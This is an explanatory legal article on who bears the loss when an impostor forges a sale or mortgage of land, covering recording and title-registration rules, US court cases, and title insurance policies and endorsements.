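# Who bears the loss when a property transfer is forged, and how the rules stand up to AI-enabled fraud

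## Forged transfers and the parties who may bear the loss

A forged transfer is a deed, transfer or mortgage of land that the true owner neither signed nor authorised. Typically an impostor poses as the owner of a house or plot, sells it to an unsuspecting buyer, and disappears with the money. The owner and the buyer, both innocent, then claim the same land, and often a bank has lent the buyer most of the price. Legal systems differ on whether the owner or the buyer gets the land, whether the other is compensated, and by whom. The fraud is rare, but a single case can put a family's largest asset at risk. HM Land Registry (2025), the registry for England and Wales, identified only 86 fraudulent applications among some 4.4 million in 2024–25.

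### How land changes hands

In a sale of land, the buyer and seller agree on a price, the seller signs a deed (the document that transfers ownership), the buyer pays, and someone sends the deed to a public registry. A buyer who borrows also signs a mortgage, which lets the lender have the land sold if the loan isn't repaid.

Ownership and mortgages are property rights. The economist Benito Arruñada explains in *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent* that a property right holds against everyone and survives a sale of the land, while a contractual right holds only against the person who made the promise. Because nobody can validly reduce a property right without its holder's consent, a careful buyer has to find out who holds rights in the land and get their agreement. Public registries make that search manageable.

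In a recording system, a public office files deeds without guaranteeing that they are genuine or that anyone owns the land. France and most of the United States use this system. Under title registration, officials examine the deed, decide what effect it has, and enter the new owner in a register that itself confers or guarantees ownership. England, Germany and Spain register title, and so do the many places that copied the scheme of Robert Torrens, a nineteenth-century registrar in South Australia. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Land Registration* (2004), a buyer using a deeds register must work through a sequence of earlier deeds, while a buyer using a title register need only check that the seller is the listed owner.

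Ireland has both a Registry of Deeds and a Land Registry, and Tailte Éireann runs both. According to the agency's guide, *What is the difference between land registry title and that noted in registry of deeds*, a search in the Registry of Deeds shows only that documents exist, and the buyer must study them to learn their effect. The state guarantees the title shown in the Land Registry and must compensate anyone who suffers a loss because of the registry's mistake.

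Filing a deed has legal consequences even where nobody vouches for it. Maine law treats every later buyer as knowing about a recorded deed, whether or not they looked for it. Yet according to the final report of the Maine State Legislature's *Commission to Recommend Methods for Preventing Deed Fraud in the State* (2025), the county officials who keep the records cannot reject a deed because they suspect forgery. They must record it if a notary has acknowledged the signature and the document meets certain formal requirements, and they cannot later remove it.

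### Void and voidable deeds

Property law starts from the maxim *nemo dat quod non habet* (nobody can give what they do not have). Open Casebook's *Recording Acts*, a chapter in an American property textbook, illustrates it with George C. Parker, a con artist who specialised in selling the Brooklyn Bridge around the start of the twentieth century. Parker did not own the bridge, so his buyers got nothing, whatever papers he gave them.

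An impostor who sells someone else's house is in Parker's position. The forged deed is void, so it never has legal effect, whereas a voidable deed has effect until a court sets it aside. Judge Rivera (2015) applied this distinction for New York's highest court in *Faison v Lewis*, a dispute over a Brooklyn house that a brother and sister had inherited in equal shares. The sister gave her half to her daughter. The daughter then recorded a "corrected" deed that purported to transfer the brother's half too, and years later she borrowed $269,332 from Bank of America against the house. The brother's estate alleged that someone had forged his signature. If so, Rivera reasoned, the daughter never owned his half, the bank's mortgage could not attach to it, and recording the deed did not make it valid.

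Consent separates void deeds from voidable ones. An owner whom a swindler tricks into selling still meant to sign the deed, so the consent is real and the deed is merely voidable. Until a court sets it aside, the swindler holds title and can pass it to a good-faith purchaser, meaning someone who pays value for land without notice of the fraud. If a stranger forges the owner's signature, the owner has not consented, so the deed is void and, under the ordinary rules, even the most careful purchaser receives nothing.

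A deed can be void even if the owner's signature is genuine. New York State courts distinguish fraud in the inducement, where the owner knows what the document is but signs because of a lie, from fraud in the factum, which makes the deed void and covers both forgery and signatures obtained under false pretenses. If an elderly owner signed a deed believing it was a loan application, the deed would be void.

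A void deed has no legal effect, but in the public record it becomes a cloud on title, a document that makes ownership look doubtful. The real owner may then struggle to sell the property or borrow against it. As the Maine State Legislature's commission pointed out, the forgery may not be apparent to someone searching the records, so a later buyer may trust the wrong seller.

A forged transfer is void under ordinary property law, but a legislature can change that result. On what the Scottish Law Commission calls a "positive" register, registration confers ownership even when the deed was forged. On a "negative" register, registration does not correct defects in the deed.

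### How an impostor sells a house

Seller impersonation means posing as a real owner to sell or mortgage that owner's land. Carrie Cote, a title attorney on the Maine commission, described how such a sale typically happens.

A forged transfer begins with an impostor searching the deeds that registries publish online, often with AI tools. The impostor looks for vacant land, property without a mortgage, and owners who are elderly or live in another state. Property without a mortgage is attractive because there is no lender to deal with at the sale or repay out of the price.

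Next the impostor contacts an estate agent, usually by email or through an online form, and asks to list the property. Maine law does not require any particular identity check at this point. If one agent hesitates, the impostor tries others.

Once a buyer appears, a title insurance company generally searches the records and handles the closing, when documents and money change hands. The search offers limited protection because it confirms that the person named as seller owns the property, but not that the person sending the emails is that owner. The impostor asks to sign by post and proposes a notary, the official who is supposed to verify the signer's identity. Often this "notary" is another impostor with forged credentials. In a 2024 survey by the American Land Title Association, the title insurers' trade body, 43% of responding title companies called fake notary credentials at least somewhat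 common in these frauds, and 26% said the same of false identity documents that fooled a notary. Impostors commonly have the owner's birth date, driving licence or social security number.

After the closing, the settlement agent (who handles the papers and the payment) has the deed recorded, and the municipality changes its tax records to match. The payment goes by wire, often first to a domestic account and then to a foreign or untraceable one.

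Owners tend to find out by accident. In Rockland, Maine, a neighbour rang an owner who lived in New Hampshire to tell him about the "For Sale" sign on his property, and that sale failed. In Concord, Massachusetts, thieves sold a couple's vacant land to a buyer who started building a house on it, according to CBS News' *FBI Boston warns property owners, real estate agents about "title pirates"*. ALTA's *FBI Boston Issues Quit Claim Deed Fraud Warning* (2025) relays the FBI's warning that these frauds often go unnoticed until the money has gone and the sale is on record. The 2024 survey of title companies was somewhat more encouraging, with 46% saying it was at least somewhat common to catch the fraud before closing and 26% saying it was at least somewhat common to miss it until after recording. These figures reflect how often companies encounter each outcome, not shares of all frauds, and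 they leave out any fraud that nobody has yet discovered.

Seller impersonation differs from synthetic identity fraud, which the Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* defines as combining personal information to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain. Some of that information often comes from real people. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives the example of combining one person's licence number with another's bank account number. An invented person owns no land, so a synthetic identity is of little direct use for selling somebody's house, but it could serve elsewhere in the scheme, say as a sham buyer or as the holder of the account that receives the money. Checking whether a seller's details belong to a real person may expose a synthetic identity, but an impostor using the owner's own details will pass. To catch the impostor,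 the check has to confirm that the person at the other end of the transaction is the owner on the record.

### A $400,000 house with several claimants

Suppose Owner has a mortgage-free house worth $400,000. Impostor, posing as Owner, sells it to Buyer for its full value. Buyer pays $100,000 in cash and borrows the remaining $300,000 from Lender, which takes a mortgage on the house. Impostor disappears with the $400,000. Owner, Buyer and Lender are all innocent, and leaving aside fees and any compensation, what each of them loses depends on who ends up with the house.

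| Party | If Owner has the house | If Buyer has the house |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Keeps a house worth $400,000 | Loses a house worth $400,000 |
| Buyer | Loses $100,000 in cash and still owes Lender $300,000 | Keeps the house, subject to the mortgage |
| Lender | Can claim $300,000 from Buyer, but has no house as security | Has both Buyer's promise to repay and the house as security |

The total loss is $400,000 in both columns. In the first column, the split between Buyer and Lender depends on whether Buyer can repay a loan for a house Buyer does not own.

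Buyer may also sell the house to Second Buyer before anyone notices the fraud. Buyer dealt with an impostor and relied on a forged deed, whereas Second Buyer receives a genuine deed from the person registered as owner, and the only error is in the register. The Scottish Law Commission calls Buyer's problem a "transactional error" and Second Buyer's a "Register error", and some systems protect against one but not the other.

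Impostor might instead mortgage the house. Posing as Owner, Impostor borrows $300,000 from Lender and signs a forged mortgage. There is no Buyer, and the record still names Owner, so the dispute is between Owner, who never borrowed anything, and Lender, which has paid out the money. HM Land Registry's *High profile case shows how property fraud can happen* (2017) describes a real case in which Diane Moorcroft impersonated the owner of a mortgage-free, rented-out house in Kensington, London, and with her daughter, Laylah De Cruz, obtained a £1.2 million bridging loan on it. Registry staff recognised the application as fraudulent and cancelled it, so the owner lost nothing, but the loan company had already advanced the money.

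### Why suing the forger seldom helps

Impostor is in principle liable for the whole loss, but Owner, Buyer or Lender may be unable to recover it. A claim against Impostor is a contractual or other personal claim, and Arruñada points out that the value of such a claim depends on whether the debtor can be found and has the means to pay. Unlike land, a debtor can move away, and may have no assets for a court to seize when payment is due.

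A forger has every reason to avoid being found or made to repay. The victims know only a false name and perhaps an emptied bank account. In the Boothbay Register's *Will the real landowner please stand up?*, the Maine property lawyer Bruce Harris said, "The scammer is gone and they're like a ghost at that point." The Maine State Legislature's commission also said that the difficulty of finding perpetrators and holding them responsible was a reason to concentrate on prevention. Some forgers are imprisoned, as Moorcroft was for three years and De Cruz for five, but a prison sentence does not by itself repay a lender.

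### Who keeps the land, and who pays whom

When the forger is out of reach, every system has to decide who keeps the land and who compensates whom. Lawyers sometimes describe each claimant's choice as one between the "mud" and the "money". A system can return the house to Owner and pay Buyer, leave it with Buyer and pay Owner, or give one of them the house and the other nothing. Any compensation may come from the state, a private insurer or a professional who failed to spot the impostor. The rules can also change. Scotland's 2012 legislation changed which party gets the land and which gets compensation in some disputes, as the Law Society of Scotland's *How far can we rely on the register* explains.

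Owner can argue that they had the land first and never consented to the transfer, and that a long attachment to a home may make it worth more to them than the market price. Buyer can argue that they bought in good faith and that, if purchasers cannot rely on the registry, each sale needs a slower and more expensive investigation. Both would usually prefer the house to compensation. The Scottish Law Commission observes that compensation involves a claim, possibly a dispute over the amount, and months of delay before the loser can buy somewhere else.

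The Commission draws on Thomas Mapp, a scholar of Torrens registration, to identify a problem with the argument for Buyer. A rule that lets Buyer acquire Owner's house through one forgery will also let a stranger acquire Buyer's house through a later one. The rule therefore protects Buyer at the time of purchase but makes Buyer easier to dispossess afterwards. Traditional property law puts the owner's security first, which makes existing owners safer but exposes anyone who buys to the risk that a signature somewhere in the history of the title was false. The Commission concluded that full security of ownership and full ease of transfer cannot coexist, and it favoured a compromise in which the acquirer often, but not always, keeps the land.

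## Recording systems, where a forged deed passes nothing

Every American state has a recording act, a statute that decides who gets the land when two buyers hold deeds to it. These acts can favour a buyer whose seller had already sold the land to someone else, but they rank only genuine deeds. With a few exceptions, Owner keeps the house even if Buyer files the forged deed, and Buyer and Lender bear the loss.

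### Three kinds of recording act

Before recording acts existed, if an owner sold the same plot twice, the earlier buyer kept it and the later buyer could only sue the seller. Donald Kochan's *Dealing with Dirty Deeds* explains that this encouraged fraud, because buyers had no public record to check for earlier sales. Under recording acts, buyers who don't file their deeds can lose the land, which pushes them to file.

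Suppose Seller owns a plot, sells it to Ann on Monday and sells it again to Ben on Tuesday. Both deeds carry Seller's real signature. By Tuesday Seller has nothing left to sell, so under the *nemo dat* maxim Ben should get nothing. The recording acts make an exception for Ben if he meets conditions that vary from state to state.

Under a race act, such as North Carolina's, whoever records first wins, even if they knew about the other sale. Under a notice act, such as Kansas's, a later buyer wins if they paid for the land without notice of the earlier sale. A race-notice act, such as California's, protects a later buyer only if they lacked notice and recorded first. Very few states have pure race acts, and Kochan describes the rest as about equally divided between notice and race-notice.

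| What happens | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben knows about Ann's deed but records before she does | Ben wins | Ann wins | Ann wins |
| Ben knows nothing of Ann's deed, and Ann records on Wednesday, a day before him | Ann wins | Ben wins | Ann wins |
| Ben knows nothing of Ann's deed and records before she does | Ben wins | Ben wins | Ben wins |

Buyers have notice of what they actually know, of every properly recorded deed, whether or not they looked, and of anything they would have learned by following up a warning sign. If Ann records on Monday afternoon, Ben can't win under any of the three acts.

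### Why the acts do not rescue a forged deed

Ann risks losing the plot because she did not record a real sale, so Ben could not find it. Owner's deed, by contrast, is on record, and there is no earlier sale for Buyer to have missed. The signature on Buyer's deed is forged, and Owner could not have prevented that by filing anything.

North Carolina's act has the same limit in its wording. It protects people who purchase "from the donor, bargainor or lessor", meaning the person who made the unrecorded deed. Ben bought from the person who had sold to Ann, but Buyer bought from Impostor, who had never owned the property. If a stranger had forged Seller's signature on Ben's deed, Ann would keep the plot even if Ben recorded first in a race state.

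New York's highest court held in 1899, in *Marden v Dorthy*, that the state's recording statute applies to "genuine instruments and not to forged ones". Judge Rivera relied on that decision in *Faison v Lewis* and cited courts in Maryland, Montana, Georgia, Oregon, New Mexico and Arkansas for the general principle that a forged deed transfers no title. Paying full value with no reason for suspicion protects a buyer only against defects that good faith can cure, and forgery is not one of them.

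### The $400,000 house under this rule

Owner keeps the house, free of any mortgage. Buyer has paid $100,000 in cash for nothing. Lender's mortgage is void because Buyer never owned the house, but Buyer signed the loan and may still owe the $300,000. Buyer bears the entire $400,000 loss if they repay the loan in full, but Lender bears $300,000 of it if Buyer goes bankrupt before repaying anything. Buyer may also lose whatever they have spent on the house since moving in, as the Maine State Legislature's commission warned.

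If Impostor had instead mortgaged the house in Owner's name, Lender would have no genuine borrower to pursue and would bear the $300,000 alone.

Now suppose Buyer sells to Second Buyer for $400,000 before anyone discovers the fraud. Buyer uses the proceeds to pay off Lender and recovers the $100,000. Second Buyer gets no title, because Buyer had none to pass on. This is true even though Second Buyer's deed is genuine and a search of the registry would show an apparently unbroken series of sales. Owner can reclaim the house from Second Buyer, as Owner could have from Buyer, and a lender who financed Second Buyer's purchase would lose its security too.

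Second Buyer may be able to sue Buyer, if Buyer's deed included a promise of good title. Buyer would then owe up to $400,000. Without such a promise, or if Buyer has no money, the loss stays with Second Buyer. Further sales can shift the loss from one innocent person to another, but the latest buyer still does not own the house.

### What the recorder can do, and what it costs to clear the title

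Recorders mostly check a deed's form. In Maine, they look for a notary's acknowledgment, a printed name below each signature, legible text and adequate margins. Two New York property lawyers, Fisch and Gogliormella (2026), write in *Sovereign Citizen Deed Fraud Threatens Property Owners* that many American recorders don't confirm that the person signing as seller appears in the property's chain of owners. To get a deed recorded, a forger needs a completed form, a notary's stamp and a modest fee.

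An owner also can't simply ask the recorder to delete the deed, because, as HousingWire's *Some title insurance policies protect against home title theft does yours* explains, the clerk has no way of knowing who is telling the truth. If clerks could remove a deed whenever its supposed signer disowned it, a dishonest seller could take a buyer's money and then have the genuine deed removed. Some states are now giving recorders more power to act on suspicion, but in most places the dispute has to go to court.

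Until a court decides, the forged deed remains a cloud on title. This can be disruptive enough that some people record false deeds purely to cause trouble. Fisch and Gogliormella describe members of the "sovereign citizen" movement, who claim to be exempt from government authority, filing deeds and liens against the property of judges, prosecutors and witnesses in retaliation for earlier cases. The filings have no legal merit, but the victims have to spend time and money removing them.

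Several victims in Maine tried a cheaper remedy, recording affidavits swearing that they had not signed the deed. Members of the Maine State Legislature's commission generally agreed that such an affidavit warns later buyers of a dispute but does not settle who owns the land, so a cautious buyer would still stay away.

The owner therefore normally has to sue to have the deed declared void. In Maine the filing fee is $175, and having a sheriff deliver the papers to each defendant costs roughly $40 to $75. If the owner proves the forgery, the court issues an order, which the owner can record for another $40.

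Legal fees are the main expense. Members of the Maine State Bar Association estimated that a case would take three to six months. At hourly rates of $200 to $600, they expected legal fees of a few thousand dollars for a simple, uncontested case and $10,000 to $20,000 for a contested one. An innocent buyer who fights the case may pay a similar amount and still lose the house. These are informed guesses, since the lawyers knew of no past Maine case of this kind. HousingWire gives a longer estimate of at least six months and often several years, during which the owner cannot sell or refinance.

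An owner may be able to claim these costs from the forger. Arizona, for example, makes anyone who knowingly records a forged deed liable for the owner's legal fees plus at least $5,000 or triple the damage, whichever is greater, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of *SB 1479* (2026). But such a claim is worth little if nobody can find the forger.

### When the owner really signed, or misled the buyer

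The outcome can reverse if Owner signed the deed. Suppose Impostor tricked Owner into knowingly selling the house in return for a worthless promise, and then resold it to Buyer. A deed obtained this way is only voidable, so Buyer keeps the house and Lender's mortgage stands if Buyer paid value without notice of the fraud. Owner, though still a victim of fraud, now bears the $400,000 loss.

The buyer has to prove good faith. A New York appeals court applied this rule in October 2025 in *Alli v. Navins Holdings, Inc* (published on FindLaw). Two buyers said they had paid $440,000 for a property, but their only evidence was their own sworn statement. They also failed to show that they were unaware of anything that would lead a careful buyer to ask questions. The court refused to end the case in their favour.

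New York weakened the protection of some purchasers in 2023. The amended section 266 of its Real Property Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Rights of purchaser or incumbrancer for valuable consideration protected* (2023), presumes that a purchaser or lender had notice of fraud in certain sales of mortgaged property. The presumption applies when the buyer and seller are not "associated parties", such as close relatives, and nobody records a statement from the mortgage lender that the debt has been paid or that someone is taking it over. An ordinary sale usually deals with the seller's mortgage. When a sale doesn't, the former owner may have lost the house and still owe the loan, and the law now treats that as a warning sign for the buyer. The buyer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

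This would not help Owner in the running example, because Owner's house has no mortgage. It also adds little where the deed is forged, since Buyer would lose even after proving complete innocence. It matters most to people tricked into signing. *New York Governor Hochul Signs Anti-Deed Theft Bill into Law*, by the law firm Hinshaw, explains that the same legislation also helps them when someone has a criminal conviction for deed theft. Courts then presume that the transfer was fraudulent, and the convicted person has to prove otherwise.

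Owners can also lose their protection through their own conduct. Under estoppel, a person who leads someone else to rely on a statement may be unable to deny it later. If Owner discovered the sale before closing and assured Buyer that the signature was genuine, a court could refuse to let Owner claim the deed was forged. Estoppel is unlikely to matter in a typical seller impersonation, because an owner who doesn't know about the sale has told Buyer nothing to rely on.

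### Whether an owner can wait too long

In *Faison v Lewis*, Bank of America argued that the brother's estate had sued too late. New York gives fraud victims six years to sue, or two years from when they discovered the fraud or reasonably could have, whichever is longer. The disputed deed dated from December 2000, and the estate sued in August 2010. The court ruled four to three for the estate, holding that no time limit applies to a claim that a deed is forged.

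Rivera's main argument was that a time limit exists to bar stale claims and cannot give legal effect to a document that never had any. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, agreed that a forged deed is void but did not think that settled whether the time limit applied. In New York, when a time limit expires, the claimant generally loses the remedy but keeps the underlying right, so a court could reject a late claim without declaring the forgery valid. That seems a good answer to Rivera's logical argument, so the decision would have to rest on the policy arguments.

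Lippman feared that an owner who knew about a forgery could wait until the main defence witness had died, by which time any number of innocent buyers might have relied on the deed. Rivera replied that old claims are also harder for owners to prove, and that the two-year discovery period already exposed titles to challenge long after a sale. But the discovery period would not have helped this estate, because the brother's daughter had first sued over the deed in 2002, seven years before the bank made its loan. A court had dismissed that case because she was not yet the estate's administrator. She explained the later delay by saying that a lawyer, since disbarred, had led the family to believe he had already won a judgment.

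Harvard Law School's note on the case, *No statute of limitations bars a claim to set aside a forged deed* (2015), defends the result by arguing that any other rule would let a forger steal property and get away with it. That argument is strong when the forger still holds the land, but weaker against a bank that lent money on the land in good faith, because the forger may have spent the money and the court is choosing between two innocent parties.

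### Getting title without a valid deed

Someone with no valid deed can still become the owner through adverse possession, which usually requires occupying the land openly and continuously for a period set by the state. The title comes from the occupation and the owner's failure to sue in time, so a rule that forged deeds are void does not necessarily prevent adverse possession. Buyer might acquire the house this way by living there undisturbed for long enough.

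Until 2026, Arizona had a much easier form of adverse possession for land in cities and towns. Anyone with a recorded deed who claimed ownership and paid the property taxes for five years could obtain full title without occupying the land. In *Forged Deeds Can Still Win*, the title lawyer Ryan Squire (2025) calls this a form of "paper title" adverse possession.

In *Dominguez v. Dominguez* (2025), Arizona's Supreme Court had to decide whether a forged deed counted. A deed recorded in 2003 purported to transfer a vacant lot from Magdalena Dominguez and her former husband to their son and his wife, Renee. The son and Renee paid the taxes from then on. Magdalena discovered the deed in 2020, after her son's death, and said it was forged. Renee said her husband had originally bought the lot and only put it in his parents' names.

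Timmer held that the deed qualified even if it was forged. The statute itself transferred title after five years, so the deed only had to look valid. People with valid deeds would not have needed the statute. Two neighbouring statutes contained exceptions for forged or dishonest claims, but this one did not. Good faith was also irrelevant, as the court had held in 1917. Timmer distinguished *Faison* because Renee was relying on the statute, not the deed. But the court sent the case back to decide whether the five years should have started only when Magdalena discovered the deed, or paused because of Renee's alleged misconduct.

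Three judges agreed with the result but warned that it gave criminals a "blueprint". A swindler could befriend an elderly owner, record a forged deed and pay the taxes for five years, perhaps with the victim's own money. The rule also endangered absentee owners of vacant land, whom impostors already target, because a claimant did not have to move in or build anything that a neighbour might notice. In the running example, if the house stood in an Arizona city, an innocent Buyer could also have taken it from Owner by paying the taxes for five years, and the statute offered Owner no compensation.

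The legislature responded within a year by repealing the five-year statute in a 2026 act. The House approved the bill 49 to 0. The act took effect on July 24, 2026, according to the National Notary Association's *AZ Senate Bill 1479* (2026).

Florida protects titles based on old forgeries in a different way. Its courts say that a forged deed can be challenged at any time, and Rivera cited them in support of New York's rule. But Lippman pointed out that Florida also has a marketable title act, which with some exceptions treats a properly recorded deed as valid after 30 years. Florida's Supreme Court has said that a title based on a forged deed can then defeat a valid deed recorded earlier. The 30-year wait gives an owner a far better chance of noticing that something is wrong than Arizona's five years.

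### How well the rule protects owners

Companies that sell "title lock" monitoring warn that a forger can steal a home by filing a deed, or borrow against it and leave the owner with the debt. Lawyers and title insurers often reply that this is legally impossible. The Pennsylvania Bar Institute tells lawyers in a course description that a forgery conveys neither ownership nor a mortgage. A litigator in a Lew Sichelman column says that a forged deed conveys nothing, and Diane Tomb, head of the American Land Title Association, agrees.

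Under recording systems, the right person is entitled to the house in nearly all forgery cases. But the law professor Stewart Sterk (2023) argues in *Title Theft* that many victims struggle with the costs and delays of winning it back, especially the people with few resources whom scammers often target. He wants title insurers to cover more of that burden. In a 2026 article for BridgeDetroit, a Michigan State University law professor who has represented dozens of victims similarly says that procedural gaps in title systems disproportionately harm elderly, low-income and minority homeowners.

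The cost Sterk describes looks bearable for the $400,000 house. A contested case at the top of Maine's range would cost Owner $20,000, or 5% of the property's value. But legal fees do not fall in proportion to the price of the land, so the same case over a $60,000 vacant lot would cost a third of its value. Owner also has to pay the lawyer before winning, while the cloud on title makes it hard to borrow against the property. An owner who cannot raise the money still has legal title, but may be unable to sell the house or remove a buyer who has already moved in.

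## Title insurance and what it pays after a forgery

Under recording systems, Buyer and Lender bear the loss and Owner is left with a legal bill. In the United States, private title insurance can cover both the loss and the legal bill, depending on who bought which policy. A title policy pays or defends an owner or lender whose title proves defective. It does not change who owns the land, so the forged deed stays void.

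### How a title policy works

A title policy mainly covers defects that already exist when the insurer issues it, such as an unpaid tax bill or a forged signature on an old deed. Most insurance covers future events in return for a regular premium, but a title insurance customer pays one premium, usually at closing. The actuary Joseph Petrelli says the cover lasts as long as the customer has an insurable interest in the property.

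Before issuing a policy, the insurer or its agent searches the public records and tries to fix any problems. Sterk (2021), in *Title Insurance*, describes this as eliminating risk rather than spreading it. Petrelli likens a title policy to "a closed claim file" because the insurer has resolved most problems before cover begins.

A search of public records does little to expose an impostor who poses as the recorded owner. In a study that ALTA commissioned, the actuarial firm Milliman counts fraud and forgery among the problems that such a search cannot identify. For these risks, title insurance works much like fire insurance, with the premiums of many customers covering the losses of a few.

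Lenders and owners need separate policies. Most lenders require a lender's policy, which protects only the mortgage, and make the buyer pay for it. An owner's policy, which protects the buyer's stake, is optional in most places. If Buyer paid only for a lender's policy, the insurer would cover Lender's $300,000, but Buyer would lose the $100,000 in cash. Buyer might also still owe the loan, because an insurer that pays a lender can often take over the lender's claim against the borrower.

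A cash buyer has no lender to require title insurance, and impostors seem to favour cash buyers. In ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study Report* (2024), 88% of title companies that had encountered attempted frauds said cash transactions were an at least somewhat common warning sign.

### Forgeries after the policy date

Insurers across the country use ALTA's model policies. A buyer can usually choose between the standard Owner's Policy and the enhanced Homeowner's Policy. ALTA compared the two in a presentation to state insurance regulators, published in NAIC's *Title Insurance (C) Working Group* (2026). The standard policy lists 10 covered risks and the enhanced policy lists 33. Both cover a buyer whose title is defective because of an earlier forgery or impersonation, and both require the insurer to defend the buyer in court and pay for losses.

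The standard and enhanced policies differ on forgeries committed after the policy date. The standard policy excludes defects that arise after that date, apart from "gap" cover for the short period before the buyer's deed is recorded. The enhanced policy extends four of its covered risks past the policy date, including forgery. If an impostor sells the customer's house ten years after the customer bought it, only the enhanced policy covers the loss.

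The enhanced policy costs about 20% more, according to a draft consumer guide from the NAIC, the national association of insurance regulators. First American's *Home Buying Guide* cites research by the mortgage company Fannie Mae that put the average cost of title insurance at 0.42% of the purchase price, or $1,680 for a $400,000 house. At that price, the enhanced policy would cost roughly $340 more, though prices vary by state.

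In 2024 this coverage was unavailable in Florida, New Mexico, Oregon and Texas. ALTA notes that it is also restricted to land with a one-to-four-family home, so owners of vacant land can only buy the standard policy. Yet vacant land was the most widely reported target in the 2024 survey. Among companies that had seen fraud attempts, 85% said attempts were at least somewhat common on vacant land, compared with 12% for primary residences.

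Where regulators had approved enhanced policies, title companies reported that an average of 42% of their customers chose one in 2023. That figure covers only people who bought policies that year, so the share among all homeowners could be quite different. Impostors prefer property without a mortgage. ALTA has offered the enhanced policy only since 1998, so someone who bought a house before then and has since paid off the mortgage is unlikely to have one.

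### The $400,000 house with and without insurance

Suppose Owner bought the house several years ago, and Impostor has just sold it to Buyer for $400,000. Owner has to sue to clear the title, and Buyer contests the case. Each side pays $20,000 in legal fees, the top of the range that Maine lawyers estimated. The table shows how each policy would change the outcome for its holder.

| Policy | What the insurer owes | What the policyholder still loses |
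|---|---|---|
| Owner has no policy | Nothing | Up to $20,000 in legal fees |
| Owner has a standard policy | Nothing, because the forgery came after the policy date | Up to $20,000 in legal fees |
| Owner has an enhanced policy | The cost of clearing the title, or payment for the loss up to the policy amount | Mainly time, while the title remains in doubt |
| Buyer has a standard or enhanced policy | A legal defence and up to $400,000 | The house, plus any money spent on improving it |

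Buyer needs only a standard policy because the defect, the forged deed through which Buyer acquired the house, already exists when the cover begins. With $400,000 from the insurer, Buyer can repay Lender and recover the $100,000. If Lender has a policy too, the insurers do not pay twice for the same $300,000.

The enhanced policy is valuable to Owner because it includes a duty to defend. Owner never lost title to the house but needs a court to confirm it. According to the Maine State Legislature's commission, the insurer can choose to meet a valid claim by negotiating a settlement with everyone involved, suing to clear the title, or paying for the loss up to the policy amount. An insurer would normally rather spend $20,000 on a strong case than pay Owner for a house that Owner still owns.

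The cap matters more to Buyer. The policy amount is usually the purchase price, though some policies adjust it for inflation. If the house is worth $500,000 by the time someone discovers the forgery, Buyer may receive only $400,000. The commission also thought insurers probably would not have to pay for improvements. If Buyer had spent $60,000 on a new kitchen and roof, Buyer would lose that money.

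If Second Buyer bought from Buyer before anyone noticed the fraud, a standard policy would cover Second Buyer against the earlier forgery, as it would an insured Buyer, up to the price Second Buyer paid. Without a policy, Second Buyer might sue Buyer for breaking a promise of good title. First American notes that a policy may still cover a former owner whom a later buyer sues, so Buyer's old policy could help.

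The standard policy form excludes defects that the policyholder knew about and did not disclose to the insurer. If Buyer realised before closing that the seller was an impostor and went ahead without telling the insurer, the insurer could refuse to pay.

When Buyer has an owner's policy, nearly all of the loss therefore passes to Buyer's insurer. The property scholar Dale Whitman made this point in *Forged deeds and Title Lock*, an online discussion of companies that sell deed monitoring to homeowners. He wrote that an owner may have to pay for some litigation, but the "real loss" will probably fall on the innocent buyer's "hapless title insurer."

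### The 2025 endorsements

In 2025 ALTA introduced two endorsements (optional additions to a policy) that insure owners with standard policies against later forgeries. It told regulators that some states did not allow the enhanced policy and that buyers in others seldom chose it. It also complained that companies outside the insurance industry were selling "odd and ineffective products" to fill the gap.

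Monitoring services are one such alternative. The Maryland Insurance Administration, a state regulator, warns that they are not insurance and cannot stop anyone from filing a fraudulent deed. They alert the owner after a new document appears in the records, and the owner still has to take legal action to correct the records.

Old Republic Title's *ALTA Endorsements Guide* reproduces the text of both forms. ALTA 49 is for people buying a new standard policy. It covers loss if someone impersonates the policyholder and records a forged deed or mortgage after the policy date, and the insurer waives the usual exclusion for later defects. ALTA 49.1 adds the same protection to an existing standard policy. The insurer must first search the records from the original policy date onwards, and the owner must disclose any problems they know about.

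These endorsements have some of the same gaps as the enhanced policy. The land must already have a one-to-four-family home on it, which again excludes vacant plots. The policyholder must be a person or an entity set up for estate planning, so an ordinary company that owns a rental house does not qualify. Neither form increases the policy amount. Because both apply only if someone impersonated the policyholder, they would not cover an owner whom a swindler tricked into signing a deed in person.

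ALTA 49.1 also requires an existing owner's policy, so someone who bought with cash and skipped the insurance would first need to get one. Iowa Title Guaranty, a state-run programme, invites homeowners to ask whether they are eligible for a policy. It offers either endorsement for a single payment of $175, according to its *Affordable Title Fraud Coverage for Your Home*. The price includes legal representation if someone later sells or mortgages the property with a forged document.

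### How much of the premium goes to claims

American title insurers collected $18.5 billion in premiums in 2025 and paid more than $667 million in claims, according to ALTA (2026). Claims were about 3.6% of premiums, down from roughly 4.2% in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, insurers paid nearly $151 million in claims against $4.5 billion in premiums, or about 3.4%, according to HousingWire's *Title insurance premiums rise to $4.5B in Q1* (2026).

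These ratios compare this year's premiums with claims on policies insurers may have sold long ago. Customers can report claims more than 20 years after buying a policy, so the ratio falls when sales rise, even if title problems are just as common. The ratio can also rise sharply. In 2009, after the American housing crash, title insurers' losses were 12.4% of premiums in California and 31.8% in Mississippi, according to Petrelli. These are incurred losses, which can include money insurers expect to pay later.

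Most of the premium pays for running the business. *Best's Market Segment Report* (2025), from the insurer-rating firm AM Best, put underwriting expenses at 92.7% of premiums in 2024, about three percentage points above the ten-year average. It attributed the high costs partly to title searches, staff and efforts to prevent losses. ALTA's *2025 Full-year Title Insurance Industry Market Share Executive Summary* (2026) put the industry's 2025 net income at nearly $1.17 billion, which was about 6% of premiums and considerably more than insurers paid in claims.

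Fraud and forgery account for a large part of what title insurers pay in claims. Milliman's *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses* (2025) examined claims reported over ten years, using data that insurers supplied and Milliman did not audit. Fraud and forgery made up 19.6% of claim costs on home purchases and 40.3% on refinancing, where an existing owner takes out a new loan. Forgery alone made up 17.7% of claim costs on refinancing. Milliman did not separate seller impersonation from other frauds.

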